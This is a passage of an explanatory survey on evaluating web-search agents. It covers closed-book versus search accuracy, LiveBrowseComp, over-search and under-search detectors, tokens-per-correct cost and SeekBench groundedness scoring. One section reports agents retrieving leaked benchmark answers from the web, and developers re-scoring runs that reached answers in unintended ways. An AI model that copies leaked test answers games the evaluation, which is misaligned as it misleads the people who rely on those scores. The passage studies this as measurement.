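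On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had a pass@4 of 44.5% closed-book and 73.0% with search, so its closed-book score was 61% of its search score. Its mean accuracy with search was 60.4%. Its closed-book mean accuracy is known only within a range, so the proportion using mean accuracy could be anywhere from 23% to 74%. Dividing the closed-book 44.5% by the more familiar 60.4% would mix the two measures.

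### Separating memory from luck

Closed-book accuracy also includes lucky guesses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) estimates how many, using a test set of questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents. Six models saw only the text of each question. They were told to answer every time and to pick at random on yes/no questions. They answered 9.1% to 15.2% of the questions correctly, averaging 11.2%. The paper attributes about 3 percentage points of that average to chance and the remaining 8 to knowledge from training.

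The paper's estimate of how many answers were correct by chance is probably too low. GPT-5 gave 75 correct answers, 34 of them to questions with two possible answers. The paper's figure for chance, 3.4% of the test set, equals half of those 34. But guessing would get about half of all two-option questions right, including ones GPT-5 missed. If there were 68 such questions, chance would account for all 34 correct answers.

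By the same calculation for the six models together, chance on two-option questions accounts for 3.0% to 6.1% of the test set, which leaves 5.1% to 8.2% for everything else. The paper also reports that models got more than half of the two-option questions right, so chance should account for less than 6.1%. That remainder may still include some luck. GPT-5 correctly gave 1934 as the founding year of Chicken Annie's Original, which looks like memory, and 30% as a US Treasury fee for debt collection, which could be a guess at a round number.

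BrowseComp questions rarely offer only two options, so a blind guess should succeed less often than it would on a two-option question. An informed guess is more likely to succeed because a model can use the clues to rule out most candidates. Repeated attempts help distinguish both kinds of guess from firm knowledge. A model that gives the same correct answer four times probably knows it, while one that gives the correct answer once and three different wrong answers seems to be guessing. Evaluators who run four attempts already have these counts and could publish them alongside pass@4.

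### Searching when the supporting documents are gone

A closed-book test shows what a model can answer without searching, but an agent with search tools may behave differently. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore tests agents on a second version of BrowseComp-Plus's document collection, with all evidence and gold documents removed. Agents could search as usual, but their searches returned only distractors and irrelevant pages. They could still give answers they already knew.

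Every model did worse in this blocked condition than with no tools at all (all figures are pass@4):

| Model | No tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The team infers that fruitless searches lead agents to abandon correct answers they already had. They argue that a robust agent would discount the useless results and keep its plausible answer.

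Some agents may have declined to answer because they found no support, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. The scoring counts this as an error, according to the paper's appendices. The LLM judge extracts a final answer from each response, records "None" if there isn't one, and marks anything that doesn't match the reference as incorrect. If an agent would have answered "Vienna" from memory but finds nothing to confirm it and reports that it could not establish Marten's birthplace, it gets the same score as an agent that answers "Graz".

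The instructions also differed between the two conditions. The closed-book prompt required a final answer and told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt told agents to avoid "unsupported speculation" and to answer once they had enough information. It required an answer only when an agent reached 250 steps or the text limit. The Kimi models, which had the lowest blocked scores, used a different search prompt based on their developer's guidance.

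The paper doesn't count abstentions separately, so we can't tell how much of the drop they explain, but it could be all of it. If agents declined to answer 76% of the questions on all four attempts and did as well as before on the rest, the average would fall from 26.1% to about 6.3%, even if no distractor misled them. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions in both conditions and record abstentions. Asking each agent for its best guess after the blocked search would also show whether it had abandoned a correct belief or withheld it.

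Whether declining to answer is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone checking a fact for publication may prefer no answer to an unsupported one. Another user might prefer "probably Vienna, but I found no source", which the judge would likely mark correct.

The blocked scores show that an agent that can answer a quarter of the questions from memory doesn't simply return those answers when its searches fail. Subtracting its closed-book score of 26.1 points from its ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much search contributed. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents also rarely answer correctly in ordinary runs that retrieve no gold document. Memory may contribute mainly by helping agents decide what to search for.

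### Where the queries come from

To examine that possibility, the team checked where each query's key information first appeared. They called a query *model-originated* if the information first appeared in the model's reasoning, and *retrieval-originated* if it first appeared in a search result.

In the opera example, suppose an agent reads the encyclopedia entry and searches for "Ilse Marten birthplace". The name came from the entry, so the query is retrieval-originated. If the agent instead searches for "Ilse Marten born Vienna" before any page has mentioned Vienna, the city came from the model and the query is model-originated.

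More than half of all queries were model-originated for every model tested, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the previous query.

This is good evidence that models supply many of their own leads, but a query that originates with the model isn't necessarily a remembered answer. BrowseComp questions describe their subjects through vague clues, so a searcher, human or model, often has to think of candidates and test them. An agent might also read that Marten studied in Vienna, infer that a regional archive could hold her birth record, and search for that archive by name. The archive's name would first appear in the agent's reasoning, even though a retrieved page prompted the idea.

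The rise in later rounds could also come from which runs last that long. Runs that find good leads tend to finish early, so the later rounds come mostly from harder questions, where search results have given the agent little to follow. Comparing early and late rounds within the same long runs would show whether agents become more reliant on their own ideas as a run goes on.

The team also checked what happened after an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer. They counted the document as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rates were low:

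| Model | Supporting evidence used within three rounds |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 32.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.7% |

Some of the unused evidence was probably redundant. BrowseComp-Plus questions average about six evidence documents each, and an agent that has already established a fact has no reason to cite a second page that states it. The three-round window also misses evidence that an agent returns to later. Even so, the low rates are consistent with agents overlooking useful pages while they pursue their own ideas.

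### Questions about the last 90 days

One way to keep models from answering from memory is to ask about things that happened after their training. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a test set of the same name, with 335 human-written questions. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the set was built.

One question describes a film by two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero. The same artist directed the film and played the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary with a March 2026 release date.

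The team built the set in five stages:

1. They collected recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and discarded any whose core facts were available earlier.
2. They removed well-known events, which developers might add to a model soon after they happen. For news, this and other filters reduced 459,000 articles to about 1,000.
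3. They removed facts that might change, such as box-office totals and league standings.
4. Trained annotators wrote multi-step questions whose answers did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question itself.
5. Other people checked each question for a correct and unique answer. They dropped it if any of three testers solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all the recent evidence.

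The recent fact in a question may be a clue rather than the answer. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of an older, related one. The answer is 2020, which a model could guess without knowing either vulnerability. Such guesses evidently didn't succeed often, because every model scored below 2% without tools.

With search, eleven models also scored much lower on the new set than on BrowseComp, with mean accuracies of 28.0% to 43.2% compared with 51.4% to 77.3%. The drops are listed as 25 to 40 points in the paper's abstract, but they range from 13.8 to 35.8 in its results table, with an average of 28.6.

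If memory had inflated the BrowseComp scores, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have fallen furthest. The six models from the blocked test give little support for that:

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | BrowseComp, mean accuracy | LiveBrowseComp, mean accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
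| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fit the expected pattern. They scored within a point of each other on BrowseComp, and the one with the higher closed-book score fell 9.3 points further. But MiniMax M2.5 fell only 2.3 points further than Kimi-K2.5, despite a closed-book score more than twice as high, and GLM 5.1 fell further than both. Six models are too few to show whether the pattern holds, and pass@4 is a rough measure of prior knowledge.

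The change in rankings is also smaller than it sounds. The team reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two test sets (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Most of the reordering comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last of the eleven models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new set. The correlation recalculated from the published scores is 0.77 with all eleven models and 0.92 without that model. The same three models (Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) lead both lists. With only 335 questions, each score has a standard error between 1.3 and 2.7 points, so the order among those three could easily be due to chance.

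The new questions seem to be about as hard for people as the BrowseComp ones. The team asked people who had not written any of the questions to solve some from both sets using web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar lengths of time. This is the best evidence that the drop has something to do with memory, since people are unlikely to know obscure facts from either set.

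But questions that are equally hard for people may still differ in difficulty for agents. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover pages from the last three months less well than older ones. The team lists this reliance on one service as a limitation. Running the agents on a fixed collection that includes the recent pages would separate the effect of not already knowing the answer from the effect of poor search coverage.

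The agents' runs were also longer on the new set. On BrowseComp, many runs ended after very few rounds, which the team interprets as agents confirming answers they already suspected. These short runs largely disappeared on the new set. The 30-minute rule in stage 5 may be part of the reason, because it removes questions that can be answered quickly.

The protection against memory is temporary. The training data of a model trained in late 2026 could include events from the previous spring, so the closed-book result below 2% applies only to the models the team tested. Keeping the set current would require new questions at regular intervals, and each one needs a lot of human checking.

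### When the test's answers are on the web

An agent can also find a test's answers by searching. Test sets are public, and people copy their questions and answers onto data-sharing sites, forums and study pages. An agent that searches for a question's wording may find one of these copies.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three Perplexity search agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents did so on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved such pages.

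To measure the effect, Han and colleagues blocked the site and repeated the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the whole HLE score would fall by 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. They checked only web addresses on one site, so they missed copies elsewhere.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical test sets and used an LLM judge to find retrieved pages that gave away the answer. Their counts imply that the agent retrieved a leaked answer on 0.9% to 7.7% of the questions in five of the sets, and on 24.3% in the sixth, MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

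The agent usually adopted a leaked answer. It got about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions right, compared with about 85% of the others. Leaving out the leaked questions would lower its overall score by only about 2 points, because it could answer most of them anyway.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raises scores by up to 4% on a medical subset of HLE. This matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% accuracy on all 149 questions and its 20.8% accuracy on those where no search result pointed to a site associated with test material. Leaked answers can explain at most half of that gap, because the agent found one on 3 of the 149 questions, or 2%. The rest may be because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty.

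Even frequent leaks of test answers add little to the score of a model that already knows nearly all of them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Developers now look for leaks in their own results. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more runs that had reached the answer in an unintended way. The same check found eleven such runs for a team of agents. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For HLE, Anthropic blocks a list of sites and pages known to contain questions or solutions. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of third-party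 notes on Claude Mythos Preview, a second model also reviews every transcript for leaks, and confirmed cases count as wrong.

The other tests for memory can miss leaked answers. A model that copies an answer from a web page may fail the same question closed-book, so its success looks like it came from searching. The retrieved text also states the answer, so the model would pass a simple check that the text supports it. Using recent questions doesn't prevent this once someone publishes them, and the LiveBrowseComp questions are on Hugging Face. Evaluators who use the live web have to inspect the pages an agent opened, but with a fixed collection they can remove copies of the test before any agent runs.

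## How can one tell which searches were unnecessary and which were missing?

*Over-search* is searching for something the model could already answer correctly or that was already in its context. *Under-search* is answering a step from memory, and getting it wrong, when the model should have searched. An agent can do both in one run and still give the correct final answer.

The terms over-searching and under-searching also apply to whole questions. An agent over-searches on a question if fewer searches, or none, would have led to the same correct answer. It under-searches if it answers wrongly and more searching would have corrected the answer. Judgments about a whole question can differ from judgments about individual searches, since a question may be impossible to answer without searching even though half the agent's searches for it were unnecessary.

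### Detectors for single steps

To identify an unnecessary search, an evaluator has to find out what the model would have answered without it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, did this by returning to the moment before each search:

1. A separate language model, QwQ-32B, splits the trajectory into search steps and non-search steps.
2. For each search step, the evaluator keeps everything up to the agent's decision to search and adds a sentence in which the agent undertakes to answer from its own knowledge.
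3. The agent continues from there and gives an answer without searching.
4. QwQ-32B compares this answer with the one the agent reached after searching. If they mean the same, the step is an over-search.

For each non-search step, GPT-4o answers the same sub-question. If the agent's answer doesn't match GPT-4o's, the step is an under-search.

Later that year, much the same team objected to this procedure. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, argue that the added sentence can clash with the agent's own line of reasoning, and that rerunning a long trajectory is slow. Their replacement leaves the trajectory out:

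1. The agent writes each step between tags, so a simple program can separate the steps.
2. The model receives the search query by itself, as a new question, and answers from memory.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether this answer matches the conclusion the agent drew after searching. If so, the step is an over-search.

For non-search steps, GPT-5 mini reads the single step and checks whether its facts are right and its conclusion follows.

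Leaving out the trajectory changes what the detector can find. Suppose an agent has just read that Ilse Marten composed *The Salt Road* and then searches for the opera's composer again. The *Search Wisely* detector flags the repeat, because the answer is already in the text. The HiPRAG detector does not, because a model that has never heard of the opera can't answer the query alone. It measures only what the model has memorized. (Some wasted searches need no memory test at all, such as those that bring no new document.)

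Both detectors check whether two answers agree, not whether they are true. If a search for Marten's birthplace finds nothing useful and the agent guesses "Graz", it will probably also guess "Graz" without searching. The detector then reports an over-search, although the agent needed a better query.

The under-search tests have a similar weakness. A non-search step can be wrong because of a logical error that no search would have fixed, and GPT-4o's reference answer may be wrong. The tests also count a lucky guess as a sound use of memory.

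Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compare the agent's action with its own belief instead. Before each decision, they prompt the model to say yes or no to whether it can answer the question confidently, given everything retrieved so far. From the probabilities of the two replies they compute

b = P(Yes) − P(No).

A step is an over-search if b is positive and the agent searches anyway, and an under-search if b is negative and the agent answers anyway. This method needs no judge, but it measures whether the agent's actions match its confidence, not whether it knows the answer. An agent that was always confident and always answered immediately would get a perfect score, no matter how often it was wrong. Qi and colleagues guard against this in training by giving no reward when the final answer is wrong.

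### Computing the two rates

HiPRAG defines the rates over all the trajectories in a test set:

over-search rate = over-search steps / all search steps

under-search rate = under-search steps / all non-search steps.

In an invented run, a model is given a longer version of the opera question: which river flows through the city where the composer of *The Salt Road* was born? Without searching, the model has no information about the opera, would wrongly give Graz as Marten's birthplace, and can correctly name the river that flows through Vienna.

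| Step | What the agent does | *Search Wisely* detector | HiPRAG detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the composer and finds Ilse Marten | needed | needed |
| 2 | Rewords the search and finds Marten again | over-search | needed |
| 3 | States from memory that Marten was born in Graz | under-search | under-search |
| 4 | Searches for Marten's birthplace and finds Vienna | needed | needed |
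| 5 | Searches for Vienna's river and finds the Danube | over-search | over-search |
| 6 | States from memory that Vienna is in Austria | correct | correct |

Of the run's four search steps, the *Search Wisely* detector flags two as unnecessary, an over-search rate of 50%, and HiPRAG's detector flags one, a rate of 25%. One of the two non-search steps is wrong, so the under-search rate is 50% by both. The final answer, "the Danube", is correct.

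The under-search rate includes step 3 even though the agent corrected the mistake one step later. The rates also have different denominators, so we can't add them or treat one as the counterpart of the other. An agent that rarely relies on memory can have a high under-search rate after only a few errors.

### How often agents over-search and under-search

*Search Wisely* reports the rates of unnecessary and missing searches for Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two open agents trained by reinforcement learning. Both agents used 7-billion-parameter models, and the questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The paper also reports how often an agent searched more times than the question has annotated hops.

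| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps answerable without searching | 27.7% | 20.2% |
| Non-search steps judged wrong | 33.98% | 63% |
| MuSiQue questions with more searches than hops | 51.2% | 10.6% |
| Bamboogle questions with more searches than hops | 40.8% | 6.4% |

R1-Searcher made fewer unnecessary searches but far more errors when it relied on memory. When it didn't search, more than 72% of its steps were wrong. For these agents, missing searches look like a bigger problem than unnecessary ones, although the error rates depend on GPT-4o's answers being right.

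The hop counts are weaker evidence. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 answered 31% of questions correctly when it made as many searches as the question had hops, and 17% when it made more. Many of the extra searches were probably attempts to recover from a failed one, not searches for something the model already knew.

HiPRAG's detector gives much lower over-search rates than the older detector. Across six agents trained without HiPRAG's step-level reward, over-search rates ranged from 3.8% to 8.4% and under-search rates from 33.9% to 57.6%. Of two similar 3-billion-parameter agents, one had an over-search rate of 21.1% by the older detector, and the other had a rate of 8.4% by HiPRAG's. The agents also differed in output format and test questions, but HiPRAG's detector should be expected to find fewer unnecessary searches because it can't detect repeated ones.

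HiPRAG's best-known result is a fall in over-search from over 27% to 2.3%, but the first figure comes from an older detector and the second from a newer one. When both rates are measured with the newer detector, over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3% for the same base model and training algorithm.

HiPRAG also reports a manual check of 200 trajectories, in which the over-search verdicts were 98.3% accurate and the under-search verdicts 95.6%. The over-search figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 5% of searches are unnecessary, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

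### Tests on whole questions

Evaluators can avoid splitting a trajectory into steps by running the same question with and without search. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, define a model's *need* for search as its failure to reach an acceptable score without it. The *utility* of search on question x is

Δ(x) = score with search − score without search.

They tried this on 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities that came up in real chat logs. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B gave descriptions of low or middling factual accuracy for 350 of them. Search improved 44% of those descriptions, but it worsened 32% of the other 150, which were already good.

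Some of that 32% may be noise. A description in the top band can only stay there or fall, so any random variation in the scoring looks like harm. Scoring a second run without search would show how much of the fall comes from chance.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when forced to search every time and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each request would have given a score of 0.94. That is an upper limit, because it uses hindsight and benefits from chance variation between runs. Still, the model evidently searched on some requests where it didn't need to and failed to search on some where it did.

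Another option is to write questions knowing in advance whether each one needs a search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news published after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 familiar ones. Mistral Small failed to search on 152 of 191 news questions. On 90 of those 152, it chose "not enough information" even though it had a search tool that could have supplied the information.

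The two selective models were partly responding to the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", while only one of the familiar questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model from −1 to 1, adding a point when it searches and answers correctly and usually subtracting one when it fails to search. Without the cues, the two models' scores fell from 0.83–0.85 to 0.57–0.58. The test also leaves out harder cases, where a model's knowledge is partial.

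Products differ widely in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. They then turned search off and repeated the prompts that had triggered a search. An LLM judge rated the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
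|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Claude's searches slightly lowered its average accuracy but made its answers somewhat more complete. This suggests that many of the searches were unnecessary, though a small average drop can also result from large gains on some prompts and losses on others.

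All four models scored higher on the prompts for which they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognizing when they don't need to search, but those prompts may simply have been easier. Detecting missed searches would require forcing the models to search on those prompts.

### Tokens per correct response

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, look for the point at which further searches add cost but no correct responses. They include questions that no search can answer, where the correct response is to say so. Their benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable for one of three reasons:

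- nobody knows the answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?")
- the question assumes something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?")
- the question is ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state)

Their measure, *tokens per correctness* (TPC), is the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones:

TPC = Σ cost(q) / Σ correct(q), with cost(q) = g + 0.25x + 500s.

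Here g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. A run scores 1 if the agent correctly answers an answerable question or declines to answer an unanswerable one. If the agent in the river example wrote 600 tokens, read 4,000 and made four searches, its total would be 600 + 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,600. Ten such runs with eight correct answers would have a TPC of 36,000 / 8 = 4,500.

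The weight of 500 tokens per search is too low for the prices the paper gives. At $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, one search costs as much as 8,333 tokens. With that weight, the river example's TPC would be about 34,900 instead of 3,600, so the published TPC values greatly understate the cost of searching.

Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches in stages. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first three:

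| Searches allowed | Correct responses | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.75% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

TPC values are comparable only within one experiment. The same model has a TPC of 1,020 in the main results, where the limit was ten searches.

The team also cut searches from the end of each successful run to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. Six models averaged 0.620 searches when 0.364 would have been enough. The paper reports this as 70.5% over-searching, which is the excess divided by the number of searches needed. Divided by the number made, the excess is about 41%. If a model guesses correctly after a shortened run, the remaining searches still count as enough, which makes the excess look larger.

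A system with a lower TPC isn't necessarily better. Across nine models, average TPC was 382 without search and 765 with it, but the models gave more correct responses with search. TPC also counts a confident wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad.

### Search and unanswerable questions

Search raised the nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures of 24.0% and 12.8% for these changes are relative, not percentage points.

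Most of the harm comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models, recalculated from the published scores, fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Leaving out Hermes3-3B hardly changes the gain on answerable questions.

Xie and colleagues suggest that documents mostly record what people know and seldom record that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when every retrieved document indicated this, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer. The questions in those two groups may differ in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

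Instructions can make up for the loss. Telling the six models that they could decline to answer raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points, and they used fewer tokens per correct response.

### When is it worth checking a remembered fact?

In step 4 of the river example, the agent searched to check its belief about Marten's birthplace and found it was wrong. Both detectors classed that search as needed. If the agent had correctly remembered "Vienna", the same search would have counted as an over-search. A check counts as needed only if the agent's memory turns out to be wrong, which the agent can't know until it has searched.

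Measures of *groundedness* reward the same check. They assess whether text the agent has retrieved supports the factual content of a reasoning step, so they give opposite verdicts on correct memories:

| What the agent remembers | What it does | Search-need measure | Groundedness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna (right) | relies on memory | good | unsupported |
| Vienna (right) | searches and confirms it | over-search | supported |
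| Graz (wrong) | relies on memory | under-search | unsupported |
| Graz (wrong) | searches and corrects it | needed | supported |

Under an over-search measure, an agent may rely on its memory whenever the memory is correct, but a groundedness measure always requires a source. Neither measure accounts for how likely the memory was to be right when the agent had to decide whether to search.

Suppose an agent remembers 100 facts, each with a 90% chance of being right, and checks them all against a reliable source. Its over-search rate is about 90%, because about 90 of the searches only confirm what it already had right, but the other ten or so correct errors. At half a cent per search, each corrected error costs about 5 cents. That is well worth paying when an error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, but not when little depends on the answer, as in a pub quiz.

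More generally, if p is the probability that memory is right, c the cost of a search and L the loss from an error, a reliable search is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

If c is half a cent, an agent should rely on memory when its confidence is above 90% if an error costs 5 cents, but only above 99.99% if an error costs $50. Xie and colleagues likewise argue that no single threshold suits every use. An agent should stop searching early in a casual conversation, while medical diagnosis can justify further searches and legal research may require exhaustive ones.

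The rule needs a reliable estimate of p, and models often misjudge what they know. It also assumes that searching never makes a correct answer wrong. If a search corrects a wrong answer with probability g and makes a right one wrong with probability h, it improves accuracy only when (1 − p)g > ph. With the rates from *To Call or Not to Call* as a rough guide (g = 0.44, h = 0.32), p must be below about 58%. When a search is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one, higher stakes are a reason not to search.

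Search doesn't always help, even when the stakes are high. On the pancreatic cancer questions in *PanCanBench* (2026), web search did not significantly improve the answers of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search on, the models sometimes left out important information that they had included without it.

Search may still have helped the reader there. Where the scoring criteria called for references, GPT-5 supplied appropriate ones 83.0% of the time. A patient or doctor can follow a reference even if it doesn't change the answer, and neither the over-search rate nor TPC measures that benefit.

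The number of searches alone doesn't show which ones were useful checks and which were wasted. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) points out that an answer may appear early in a run and the agent may spend its remaining searches on verification or detours. Evaluators could divide over-searches into those that find a first source for something the agent remembered, those that add an independent source, and those that return the same page again. Only the last kind is wasteful regardless of how much a wrong answer would matter.

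## Are the agent's stated reasoning steps supported by what it retrieved?

In many runs they are not, even when the final answer is correct. Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, took 500 Search-R1 trajectories from each of three test sets. People then labelled the errors, with a language model's suggested labels as a guide. The table covers only trajectories that ended in a correct answer:

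| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error in the reasoning | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Claim made without any evidence | 11.3% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Conclusion drawn from an irrelevant document | 4.3% | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| Other errors | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

More than half of the correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA came with faulty reasoning. The figures for MuSiQue are rough because Search-R1 answered only about 56 MuSiQue questions correctly.

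Most of these errors are failures of groundedness, which is whether the retrieved documents support a claim, regardless of whether it is true. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that the same wording can be well grounded in one set of documents and unsupported by another. "Marten was born in Vienna" is grounded if a retrieved page gives Vienna as the birthplace, even if the page is wrong.

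Labelling steps by hand is slow, so two frameworks, SeekBench and *Beyond Correctness*, use language models to do most of it. They define support differently and give Search-R1 very different scores.

### How SeekBench labels a trajectory

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, built SeekBench from 190 trajectories with more than 1,800 steps. Three experts labelled them independently in three rounds. They started with 12 kinds of label, dropped or merged those on which they often disagreed, and kept eight. The main ones are:

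- **For reasoning steps**, the purpose of the step and whether it is grounded. A step can assess what the agent knows so far, plan what to do next, or draw a conclusion from search results, which the group calls *information synthesis*.
- **For searches**, whether the query is the first one, a refinement, a follow-up or a repeat.
- **For search results**, whether they are clear and whether they are sufficient.

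The group measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The experts reached 0.811 among themselves. Compared with the experts, GPT-5 reached 0.754, GPT-4.1-mini 0.731 and GPT-4.1 0.693.

Shao and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini label 28,493 further trajectories. A kappa of 0.731 is fairly high, but when Jeon and colleagues used the same model to find Search-R1 trajectories that contained an error, it caught only 56% to 62% of them.

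The judge splits each reasoning step into separate factual claims and looks for a passage that supports each one in the text retrieved so far. The step counts as grounded only if every claim has a supporting passage. A step with no factual claims, such as "I need to find the composer", counts as not grounded.

### Scoring an invented run

SeekBench sums up the quality of a search result in an *evidence state*,

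E = C + Q,

where C is 1 if the result is clear and Q is 1 if it is sufficient. A result is unclear if it is vague or mentions several things that could match the query. It is sufficient if it seems to contain what the query asked for. Evidence is therefore poor (0), partial (1) or good (2).

Here is a run on the opera question that begins with an unsuccessful search and ends with the lucky guess described earlier:

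| Step | Latest search result | E | What the agent writes | Grounded? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 0 | "I need to find the composer." | no | searches |
| 2 | A novel and an opera with the same title, no composer named | 0 + 0 = 0 | "I should add 'opera' to the query." | no | searches |
| 3 | Encyclopedia entry naming Ilse Marten | 1 + 1 = 2 | "Ilse Marten composed it. Next I need Marten's birthplace." | yes | searches |
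| 4 | Concert programme saying Marten studied in Vienna | 1 + 0 = 1 | "Marten was born in Vienna." | no | answers "Vienna" |

A run's groundedness score is the share of its reasoning steps that are grounded, and an agent's score is the average over its runs. This run scores 1/4, or 0.25.

Only step 4 makes an unsupported claim. Steps 1 and 2 lose points because they are plans. The agent has retrieved nothing when it writes its first thought, so a run with T reasoning steps can score at most (T − 1)/T. Even the sound run, with two successful searches and no guess, would score only 2/3. An agent that answers after one search can't exceed 0.5, while one that makes nine searches can reach 0.9.

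**Calibration error.** *Calibration* here means answering at the right time. SeekBench's ideal agent answers when the evidence is good and never otherwise. The error for a run is

CE = Σₖ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − π(k)|,

where π(k) is 1 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 0 or 1. SeekBench attaches evidence to the turn that retrieved it, which leaves the final turn without any, so the table uses the latest result available to the agent at each step. Two of the four steps have E = 0, one has E = 1 and one has E = 2:

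CE = (2/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) = 0.5.

This is the share of steps at which the agent departed from the ideal. Step 4 was a real mistake, because the agent answered without finding a birthplace. But the agent was right to keep searching at step 3, since it had only found the composer. SeekBench counts step 3 as an error because the judge compares each result with the query that produced it, not with the original question.

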